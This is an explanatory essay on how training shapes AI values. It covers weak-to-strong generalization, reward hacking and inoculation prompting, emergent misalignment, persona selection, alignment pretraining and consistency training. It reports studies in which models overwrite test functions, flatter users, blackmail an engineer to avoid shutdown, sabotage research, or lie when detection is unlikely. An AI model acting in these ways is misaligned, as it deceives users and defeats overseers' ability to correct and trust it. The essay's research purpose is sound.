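| True sentiment of the review | Teacher's error | c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher had not labeled, with error rates of 16 percent on negative reviews and 29 percent on positive ones.

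The outcome depends on how the student represents the text. A classifier that only counts words can give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. It then reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, but has no basis for classifying text that contains neither word.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) states the relation between disagreement and improvement more directly:

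student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The errors are average squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. So the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

Suppose two wordings of the same answer both deserve a 6, but the teacher's scores depend on wording, so it gives them 8 and 5. The student can only give both wordings the same score, and the closest it can get to the teacher's scores is 6.5 for each. The teacher's mean squared error is (2² + 1²) / 2 = 2.5, and the misfit between student and teacher is (1.5² + 1.5²) / 2 = 2.25. The student's error should be at most the difference, 0.25, and it is exactly 0.5² = 0.25.

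If the teacher instead gives both wordings an 8 because the answer is flattering, the student fits these labels perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the student's error equals the teacher's, at 4. The student can represent this mistake exactly, so its structure does not correct it.

The result assumes that the scores the student can produce form a convex set, meaning that if it can produce two sets of scores, it can also produce any weighted average of them. It also assumes that the true scores belong to that set. Training selects the point in the set closest to the teacher's labels, and the inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

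This result depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Suppose the wording does make a difference, and the teacher's 8 and 5 are correct. The student still gives 6.5 to both, so the entire misfit of 2.25 is now error. Disagreement with the evaluator is an improvement only when the student's representation of the problem is closer to the truth. For students that can only approximate the truth, the theorem adds an error term that shrinks as they become more expressive. It also adds error terms for finite data.

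The original result covers numerical prediction with squared error, for models whose only trained part is a final layer on top of fixed features. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends this result to classification. The paper also shows that the convexity assumption can be dropped by combining several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. Neither version exactly covers fine-tuning all of a language model's weights, so the theory explains how a gain can happen but doesn't predict its size in practice.

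*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) finds three mechanisms by which a student can outperform its teacher in simplified models. In the simplest, both models use ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalizing large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, so that it fitted noise in its own data, a student with a suitable penalty can smooth out some of that noise.

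The best penalty for the teacher in this setting is the variance of the noise times the ratio of features to examples. With a noise variance of 0.5, 200 features and 400 examples, it is 0.25. A student can improve on a teacher with a penalty of 0.1, but Moniri and Hassani prove that it can never improve on one with a penalty of 0.25 or more. An overly strong penalty shrinks real patterns along with the noise, and a student using the same method cannot recover them from the teacher's labels.

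The other mechanisms give the student information that its labels lack. A student whose penalty suits the problem better can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher, and better pretraining is one way to get such a penalty. A pretrained student can also learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from the teacher and keep what it already knows about the hard part. The flu rater who can recognize a polite correction but knows no microbiology would teach the easy part, and the model would already have to know the microbiology.

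### Errors that are easy to copy

All these explanations depend on the teacher's mistakes being hard for the student to reproduce. Suppose 100 of the teacher's 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If the mistakes are scattered among unrelated questions, the student has to store 100 separate exceptions to match them all. If they are all on questions where the user states a false belief, the student can match them by learning to prefer the truth except when the user believes otherwise. The teacher is 90 percent accurate in both cases, but the student is much more likely to copy the second set of errors.

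Harris and colleagues similarly argue that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, so if a pretrained model already represents the intended concept well, that concept may be the simplest fit to imperfect feedback. The same tendency favors sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is a simple habit that accounts for a large share of the verdicts. In initial tests with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues also found that students improved more on their teachers when the errors were harder to imitate.

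Human mistakes may be especially easy for language models to copy, because pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing makes the models good at predicting what people believe. The human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' example needs only this ability. The student models in the OpenAI experiments had no comparable training in predicting a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

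Their second concern is that the students had probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining. Labels can easily bring out knowledge that people have already written down, whereas a superhuman model may hold knowledge that nobody has expressed. A small test with image models was encouraging, because the student had pretrained without labels and still did much better than its weak teacher. But image classes are visible in the images, and it is less clear that a distinction such as honest versus merely convincing would stand out in the same way.

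### One set of examples, two lessons

If the verdicts don't settle what a model learns, developers may be able to influence what it learns by other means. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two models on identical chats expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses.

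Before this fine-tuning, each model had trained on generated documents about a different model spec, a written description of how a model should behave and why. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability, the other by attachment to America. Both started from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model.

After the cheese training, the model with the affordability spec also preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The model with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so both kinds of training contributed.

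A grader reading the cheese chats would have given both models the same scores and could not have told which value each was learning. The difference came from training text that included no evaluation of the models' own outputs.

The same researchers, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short, single-turn conversations in which an assistant followed the spec, which explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort a model's judgment.

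| Model | Harmful actions before | After fine-tuning with written reasoning, but no spec documents | After spec documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is a strong baseline because its training examples included the reasoning that leads to a good answer. Its training follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method in which models learn to reason about a written policy before replying. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result.

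The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Qwen2.5-32B did about as well with them as it did without them on 40 times as much fine-tuning data. For Qwen3-32B, they cut the number of examples needed 60-fold when the examples lacked reasoning and 10-fold when they included it. But when Li and colleagues increased the data to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B learned to behave almost perfectly from examples with reasoning, without the documents. The documents then gave no advantage, perhaps because the test had become too easy to show any difference. Their advantage might also shrink in the much larger training runs of commercial developers.

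The training in these experiments made what a model learns less dependent on what graders can recognize. An email agent's decisions about its own replacement improved without anyone grading them. The method still relies on human judgment in the spec, and a model would generalize just as widely from a bad spec, since the cheese data supported either value equally well. But writing down why an agent should accept being replaced may be much easier than spotting every subtle act of self-preservation in its work.

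### Changing what a bad reward teaches

Developers can also change what a model learns from a rewarded behavior by changing the prompt paired with it. This is useful when they know the evaluator rewards something bad. A common case is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting the check rather than doing the task, for example by writing a program that handles only the inputs used in the tests.

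Reward hacking matters beyond the task itself because narrow bad behavior can spread to other tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which models learned to write insecure code that nobody had asked for. These models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

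Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent hacking learned in training from generalizing to other kinds of cheating. During training, developers add an instruction, such as a statement that hacking the tests is allowed, and they remove it before using the model. A hack still receives the same score, but because the instruction permits it, the model can learn to hack as a way of following instructions without becoming an assistant that cheats in general.

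In November 2025, Anthropic studied this kind of generalization using reward hacking in its production reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on human feedback, applied after the hacking, could leave misalignment that appeared only in some contexts. Inoculation prompting kept the hacking from generalizing into broader misalignment, even though the training still rewarded it. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used this technique in production training.

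Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of leftover misalignment after several remedies. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat data. The model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data, the rate rose to 25 percent. It was still 22.3 percent when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mix.

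The trigger need not involve code. Another model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user who was bored on a road trip. A model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior also still gave misaligned answers to code-like prompts.

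After training with inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself triggered misaligned answers, as did harmless prompts of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Less misalignment remained when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's setting, but some persisted. These were small fine-tuning experiments rather than production reinforcement learning, and the remedies often reduced the rate of misaligned answers even with a trigger.

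Inoculation can also be less effective when the model discovers the hack by itself. In a small open experiment, Qwen3-4B learned during reinforcement learning to overwrite the function that tested its code. Inoculation prompts gave only modest protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

This evidence casts some doubt on the hope that models will learn the right behavior despite their evaluators' mistakes. A large network can learn the right rule for most prompts and the wrong one for prompts that resemble the bad examples, and very few bad examples may be enough. *Countdown-Code*, a study of mathematical puzzles in which models can either solve the problem or tamper with the test, found that open-weight models picked up reward hacking from fine-tuning data in which 1 percent of the examples contained it. A filter that is right 99 percent of the time could let that much through.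 The behavior returned during reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

Evaluation-conditioned training, developed by Harris and colleagues, labels each example with a description of its evaluator. Inoculation separates the flawed part of the reward from normal use, but evaluator labels keep them connected so that the model can learn how behavior changes as evaluators improve and extend the trend to an ideal evaluator. On the addition problems, this raised average accuracy from 51.5 percent without labels to 73.8 percent.

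The standard deviation across the nine runs was 19.3 points because the method failed in three of them. In the political experiment, the original model, never trained on the slanted articles, stayed more even-handed than the model with labels, though it also refused more often (8.7 percent of responses, compared with 0.5 percent). The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction. Labels of this kind may repair part of the damage from a bad signal, but leaving out the bad data currently works better when developers can do so.

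### When correct verdicts teach the wrong thing

Models may learn more than their evaluators know, but they can also learn worse behavior than their evaluators approved. In one experiment, training only on answers without reward hacking increased reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems along with their tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially, which counted as a hack.

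The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini generate answers with an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, and it hacked 28 percent of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them with a language model and by hand, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. Hacking went down when the instruction stayed in the training prompts. But when they removed the instruction, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as from ordinary training on answers that were all hacks.

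The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. Half of these reasoning samples mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the final programs were honest. With the instruction gone, the model learned to think about passing tests unprompted. The researchers did not train on the answers alone, which would have shown more clearly whether the reasoning was responsible.

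The effect depended on how often a model hacked before training. GPT-4o also hacked more after this training, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. In all of these models, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers do not think the effect explains reward hacking in commercial models, and they confirmed the effect in only one coding task and a multiple-choice variant.

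The labels were correct for every final answer, but fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole text, so the evaluator had perfect accuracy but incomplete coverage. Reversing the contrast can reduce hacking. Other experiments did this by generating answers under prompts that discouraged misbehavior more strongly than the training prompts did.

A milder version of the problem appeared in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. Without any safeguard, the trained model hacked in 79 percent of test cases. When a perfect monitor removed every successful hack before it could affect the weights, the model still hacked 0.9 percent of the time, up from about 0.1 percent before training. Answers that solved the task correctly but also overwrote the test function did not count as hacks, so training continued to reinforce the overwriting. Penalizing hacks instead of discarding them kept the rate at about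 zero.

Researchers knew before the current generation of language models that a correct reward does not fully determine the goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent still moves and jumps competently but pursues a goal other than reaching the coin.

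CoinRun's reward contained no errors, and watching the agent more closely during training would not have helped, because the goals of going right and reaching the coin produced the same behavior. The remedy was to vary the coin's position. For a language model, the equivalent is to train on situations in which an honest model and one that merely pleases its raters would behave differently. This still requires someone to think of those situations and know which behavior is right.

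### What is left of the ceiling reading

The business-plan example showed that a model can stay honest when its evaluators cannot recognize honesty. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models improved at a task by training on a judge's verdicts and ended up better at it than the judge. The evaluator's ability therefore does not set a ceiling on the model's, even for abilities that training improves.

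The students probably already had the knowledge, and the labels only brought it out. If so, the limit depends on what the model knows and how easily training can bring it out, rather than on what the evaluator knows. The evaluator then needs to be good enough to point to the right concept, which is a lower standard than judging every case correctly.

When raters share a simple mistake, such as preferring agreement, and training continues long enough, the model should still end up only about as good as the raters on the questions affected by that mistake. The small gain in reward modeling suggests such cases may be common in the judgments alignment training depends on.

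A model can also turn out worse than its evaluator. GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from verdicts that were all correct, so a developer who improves only the accuracy of the verdicts could still get a worse model. The prompts, the reasoning in the examples and the documents a model was trained on beforehand all affect what it learns from the same scores. How much a developer can count on the model learning the better lesson depends largely on which lesson pretraining has made easier to learn.

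## What pretraining supplies before any grading

People have written about honesty, kindness and moral dilemmas for thousands of years, and a language model learns to predict much of that writing before anyone grades the model's output. This suggests another reply to the argument. If a pretrained model can already write as an honest and caring person would, evaluators only have to pick out that character, which may take far less understanding than teaching honesty and care from scratch.

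### Fine-tuning as the choice of a character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this reply in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that to predict how a forum argument or a speech by Barack Obama continues, a model has to represent what the speaker believes and wants. They call each character a model can simulate this way a persona. They think later training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it answers a user. They credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how completely it explains what AI assistants do.

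An approved reply then becomes evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, and predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that the character would give the approved reply

Suppose a base model could answer the flu question as any of three characters. A candid expert corrects false beliefs 90 percent of the time. A people-pleaser corrects them 90 percent of the time when raters know the facts, but only 10 percent of the time when raters share the user's mistake. A careless helper corrects them 30 percent of the time, whether or not the raters know the facts. The raters approve five corrections of beliefs they know to be false, then one flattering reply about a false belief they share.

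| Training so far | Candid expert | People-pleaser | Careless helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Five approved corrections | 62.4% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Then one approved flattering reply | 15.6% | 84.2% | 0.2% |

The corrections nearly rule out the careless helper, even in situations nobody graded. They leave the odds between the expert and the people-pleaser at 5 to 3, just as equally scored answers keep their starting odds. The raters' one mistake then shifts the odds sharply toward the people-pleaser, which was nine times as likely as the expert to give that reply. Real training is more gradual, and Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

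Several odd results fit the general picture. Models trained on insecure code show emergent misalignment, and Marks and colleagues point out that someone who slips vulnerabilities into another person's code is more likely to be malicious in general. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds then said that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

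If this account is right, graders should consider what a reply implies about the character who would give it. Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions confidential. When a user asks about them, the model can say it doesn't know of any, or say it can't discuss them. A rater who checks only for secrecy would approve both replies, but Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the false denial would make the Assistant more willing to lie.

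### How far a good starting point protects

Another form of the reply holds that good behavior makes up a large part of what pretraining supplies, so training can reach it easily and would not easily move the model away from it. A reader responding to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay by the Anthropic researcher Hubinger, argued that constitutional AI could work with a few short principles only because pretraining had already given the model a rich concept of goodness. The reader also argued that moving the model away from this benign starting point would take more selection than training is likely to apply.

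The amount of selection depends on the reward. In the business-plan example, with β at 0.25, flattery had to score 0.55 points higher than honesty to bring a model that began 90 percent honest down to an even split. If the model starts at 99 percent, the lead has to be 1.15 points, and at 99.9 percent it has to be 1.73. Making bad behavior ten times rarer at the start therefore raises the required lead by only about 0.58 points. A good starting point decides the outcome when evaluators are indifferent and withstands a small bias, but a reward that favors bad behavior by a few points would overcome nearly any starting point.

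### The AI characters in fiction

Pretraining text also describes liars, tyrants and machines that turn on their makers. Early in post-training, a model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the best-known AIs in fiction are bad role models. Marks and colleagues give the Terminator and HAL 9000 as examples. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to give the goal as making paperclips, a stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal.

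Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace a more serious failure to the same source. In one version of the email-agent test, the model finds evidence that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this training left a gap, which the model filled by treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story would.

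They also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They largely rejected this because misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model without their new safety data. But those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the results are weak evidence about whether training for coding or other skills contributed.

One experiment changed the name of the AI in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had another, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was quite high even under the name Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general expectations of an AI. The experiment does not rule out that a new name also made the scenario seem more fictional.

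In another experiment, the researchers tried to change those general expectations. They had a pretrained model write clearly fictional stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on a generic set of chats, and they trained a comparison model on the same chats alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often in the tests.

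The story experiment supports the reply, because behavior improved without anyone grading how the model acted in such situations. It also counts against relying on ordinary pretraining text, because the researchers had to add to that text to get the improvement.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Training a finished base model on additional stories cannot show what its original training text had taught it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that original text by training models from scratch. Their four main models each had 6.9 billion parameters, were trained on about 550 billion tokens, and differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

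The researchers pretrained four models, one of them on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to filter out most discussion of AI and of hostile nonhuman characters, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus generated documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's generated documents described an AI choosing a misaligned action in a high-stakes situation, while the other's described it choosing an aligned action and explained why it rejected the alternative.

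The test had 4,174 questions that each gave an AI assistant a choice between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The generated documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

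| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI therefore affects how a model predicts an AI will act, and adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations before applying direct preference optimization with the same 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

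Adding the good documents late in training gave much of the benefit. When the researchers added them only during a final billion tokens, the fine-tuned model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents appeared throughout. Developers could therefore try the method on an existing base model. The good documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

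After the shared fine-tuning, the model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the model pretrained only on ordinary text. This complicates the idea that models simply adopt the behavior described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target. This could also help explain why removing text about AI had less effect than adding good examples. A model trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations may not recognize the temptation to act badly, whereas the good examples often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it.

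However, each test question offers only two written choices, so a model could do well by learning which choice a good AI makes in stories, and still act differently over a long task with real tools. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and did not test reinforcement learning. The good documents also failed to prevent the broad misalignment that follows narrow training on harmful examples.

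### Doubts about long reinforcement learning

Hubinger accepts much of this picture for current models, which he considers pretty well aligned. He doubts it will last as models become more capable and developers train them on longer tasks.

As models become more capable, training may favor different characters. Hubinger imagines four personas: an aligned and a misaligned AI with less than human ability and traits from fiction, and an aligned and a misaligned superintelligence based on the model's prediction of how such systems would really behave. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so reinforcement learning favors the fictional characters. A stronger model can play one well enough for training to favor it. Hubinger thinks that behavior as theatrical as blackmail comes from something close to the fictional misaligned AI, and that the misaligned superintelligence would be much better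 at hiding its misalignment.

The reader who defended the benign starting point objected that pretraining text contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so a superintelligent persona would probably be incoherent. Hubinger replied that the shift would be gradual and that developers will apply a lot of training pressure. If he is right, more stories about admirable AIs might not be enough, because training would select for abilities that the characters in those stories lack.

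Hubinger worries most that training could stop selecting personas and build something new. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on long tasks, such as running a company. Gaining money and influence and avoiding shutdown help a model succeed at these tasks, whatever its final goal. Hubinger argues that enough of this training would produce a coherent agent with long-term goals of its own. Most such agents would have a reason to pretend to be aligned during training, so that training doesn't change their goals. A good character from pretraining would survive only if it also did whatever earns the reward.

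At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe from training on long tasks, 10 to 15 percent from training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 5 to 10 percent from pretraining alone. He has since lowered the pretraining estimate to 1 to 5 percent. These are personal estimates, and in November 2025 he thought developers had done little of the long-task training that worries him most.

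There is some evidence that later training also affects text the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide whether the model will solve a probability problem (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 such prompts, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

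A reward could also change which persona a model adopts without changing any of the personas. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the model might learn to switch to whichever persona held a user's attention. Marks and colleagues point out that the system would then pursue engagement even if no single persona had it as a goal. An evaluator who examined each persona's character would miss this.

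Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. But they describe this as an impression, and expect that much larger training runs could make the account less accurate. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet.

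### Training a model to agree with itself

If a model already has mostly good tendencies, developers might hope to strengthen them using its own outputs, without an outside judge. Consistency training does something like this by training a model to give similar answers across repeated samples, question wordings or answer formats.

Training a model to match the majority of its own answers strengthens whichever habit is already more common, whether good or bad. Suppose a model flatters mistaken users 60 percent of the time and otherwise corrects them. Developers sample three answers to each question and train the model to match the majority. The share of flattery rises to 65 percent after one round and about 90 percent after four. If it had started at 40 percent, it would have fallen to about 10 percent after four rounds.

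Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven more elaborate consistency methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They created 108 models with deliberate faults by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. To instill sycophancy, they trained only on examples in which a user correctly worked out a greatest common divisor and the model confirmed the answer. The resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied the methods and measured each fault again.

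| Fault before consistency training | Share of runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Broad misalignment from narrow bad training | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is fragile because a model hacks in many different ways, whereas sycophantic answers follow a consistent pattern of validation and praise. When they compared a smaller and a larger model on the same prompts, the models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Because sycophantic answers vary so little, sycophancy survives any procedure that rewards agreement between answers.

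Part of the effect came from training models on their own answers. When the researchers trained models on one ordinary answer per prompt, with no selection, reward hacking still became less common, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points. Training on answers the model had revised raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, so the steps meant to improve the answers probably caused the increase.

An outside judge did not solve the problem. One of the seven methods already used a separate model to rank answers. In another comparison, an external reward model chose the training answers, and sycophancy again increased while reward hacking decreased.

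The researchers put these faults in deliberately, so the experiment shows what happens when a fault is already a stable habit, not how common such faults are after ordinary pretraining. Among Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but left it almost unchanged in versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work with ordinary, mostly well-behaved models found that two of the same methods reduced sycophancy. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, rewarding a student model's confidence in its own predictions also improved results, probably because those predictions were often better than the teacher's labels. Someone still has to check whether a model's dominant habit is good before strengthening it.

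### Choosing the text is also a judgment

Choosing pretraining data is, in a broad sense, evaluation. The stories and documents in these experiments reflect judgments about good behavior, even though nobody used them to grade the models' replies. Tice and colleagues had to decide which of two actions counted as aligned before they could generate millions of documents about it. Kutasov and colleagues relied on a constitution that people at Anthropic had written. Even a developer who trains on unfiltered web text has chosen to accept whatever the model learns from it about AI.

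Pretraining text can describe honest behavior in situations where graders cannot check for it, because an author decides what happened, while a grader has to work it out. No observer of the SmartVault could tell that a perfect fake had replaced the diamond, but a story can state that the diamond is gone, that nobody could ever find out, and that the AI reported the theft anyway. A model trained on such text may still not behave that way.

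Text chosen in advance is also harder for a model to exploit. A model trained on a fixed set of stories gets no reward for finding their authors' mistakes, although it can still learn those mistakes by imitation. If every author believes that a good AI never contradicts a doctor, adding more of their stories will only reinforce the error.

Training on stories gives developers less control over what a model learns than scoring its replies does. A score applies to a particular reply, whereas a story about an honest AI may teach honesty, a style of narration, or only that honest AIs appear in stories. When Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents about misaligned AIs, it was worse than the ordinary model before fine-tuning but better afterward, which no one could have predicted from reading the documents.

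Reading the documents may also fail to reveal harmful ones. Other AI models wrote most of the added text in these experiments, and developers routinely train cheaper models on the outputs of larger ones. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, warns that removing a misaligned teacher model's visibly bad outputs may not be enough to keep unwanted traits from passing to its students. The traits could survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until triggered, or appear in one student model but not another.

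## Forming a character that no grader checks in full

Parents see only a small part of what their children will do. They praise and correct what they see, and hope this builds a character that leads their children to behave well elsewhere. Some researchers think developers could train a model in much the same way. Graders would have to judge well enough for the model to learn good values, but they would not have to judge everything it does afterward.

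### Reward as a chisel

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues on philosophical grounds against a common plan for alignment. In this plan, developers write a reward function that captures what they want, train a model on it, and hope to get a model that cares only about scoring well. A capable model of that kind would search for plans that the function scores too highly. The function would therefore have to grade correctly every plan the model could think of, including plans designed to earn an undeserved high score, a requirement Turner calls robust grading. He is 95 percent confident that graders of real-world plans will have errors that such a model could exploit.

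Turner thinks developers don't need robust grading because of how reward changes a model. The training algorithm uses the reward to compute a change to the model's weights, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The model doesn't have to treat the reward as its goal, or even represent it. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which can carve a statue without looking like one. Similarly, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs on command may first give it a treat just for lifting its front paws off the ground.

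Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They might get one that cares about diamonds, or one that cares about how many diamonds a grader expects from its plans. The two act alike as long as making diamonds is the best way to impress the grader. If the second AI finds a plan that would fool the grader into expecting a trillion diamonds, it has every reason to carry it out. The first AI has no reason to, because the plan produces no diamonds. It can still misjudge what a plan will produce, but it isn't looking for such mistakes and would want to avoid them, because they would leave it with fewer diamonds.

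On this view, grading matters most in the early and middle stages of training, while a model's values are forming. Turner points out that a superintelligent AI that did not want to change could set its own learning rate to zero, so a perfect score for its plan to build a high-tech factory would achieve little. The importance of earlier grading helps evaluators, since early outputs are the easiest for people to judge, but it also makes early errors more serious. Turner accepts that an AI that settled on bad values and then became very capable could probably avoid later corrections.

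Turner's main evidence comes from people. Human brains also learn from reward signals, but people do not live to maximize them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts on values that past rewards helped to form, and gets no reward for it. The human reward system is also easy to exploit. Turner cites a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation pleasurable and spent whole days pressing the button that triggered it, neglecting her family and her health. People came to value kindness and loyalty even though the system that trained them is far from a robust grader.

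Turner estimates that this is worth about one bit of evidence against the plan he criticizes. One bit would double the odds against the plan, from even to two to one. That seems reasonable, because brains and language models learn differently, and human reward systems have also produced many cruel and selfish people.

### Penalizing the lies that get caught

Turner illustrates the idea with a model that lies. When asked, the model says it hates dogs, then denies having said so. The trainer penalizes it whenever she catches such a lie. Perhaps it lied because pretraining led it to predict that a person in its place would lie. The penalty weakens that line of reasoning, and the model might learn to be honest where a person would not be. Turner concedes that it might also learn something entirely alien.

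It might also learn to lie only when nobody is likely to notice. Suppose an honest answer earns 0 points, a lie that goes unnoticed earns 1, and a lie that the trainer catches costs 5. If the chance of detection is p, a lie earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 5 = 1 − 6p

which is positive whenever p is below one in six. A model that lies only in those cases scores higher than an honest one. If unnoticed lies earned nothing extra, a model that lied only when it was sure to escape notice would match the honest one's score, just as the human simulator matches the truthful reporter's.

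Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defends a general version of this worry in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He argues that rewards based on a model's behavior, which include almost all those in use, will eventually lead to AI that pretends to cooperate while secretly looking for chances to do serious harm. His argument is mainly about future AI that works like a brain, and he extends it to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. A model that gets most of its abilities and much of its honesty from pretraining would not meet that condition.

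Some AI agents already seem to take a strong interest in how they are scored. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents in a real hacking incident had spent days trying to trick the scorer.

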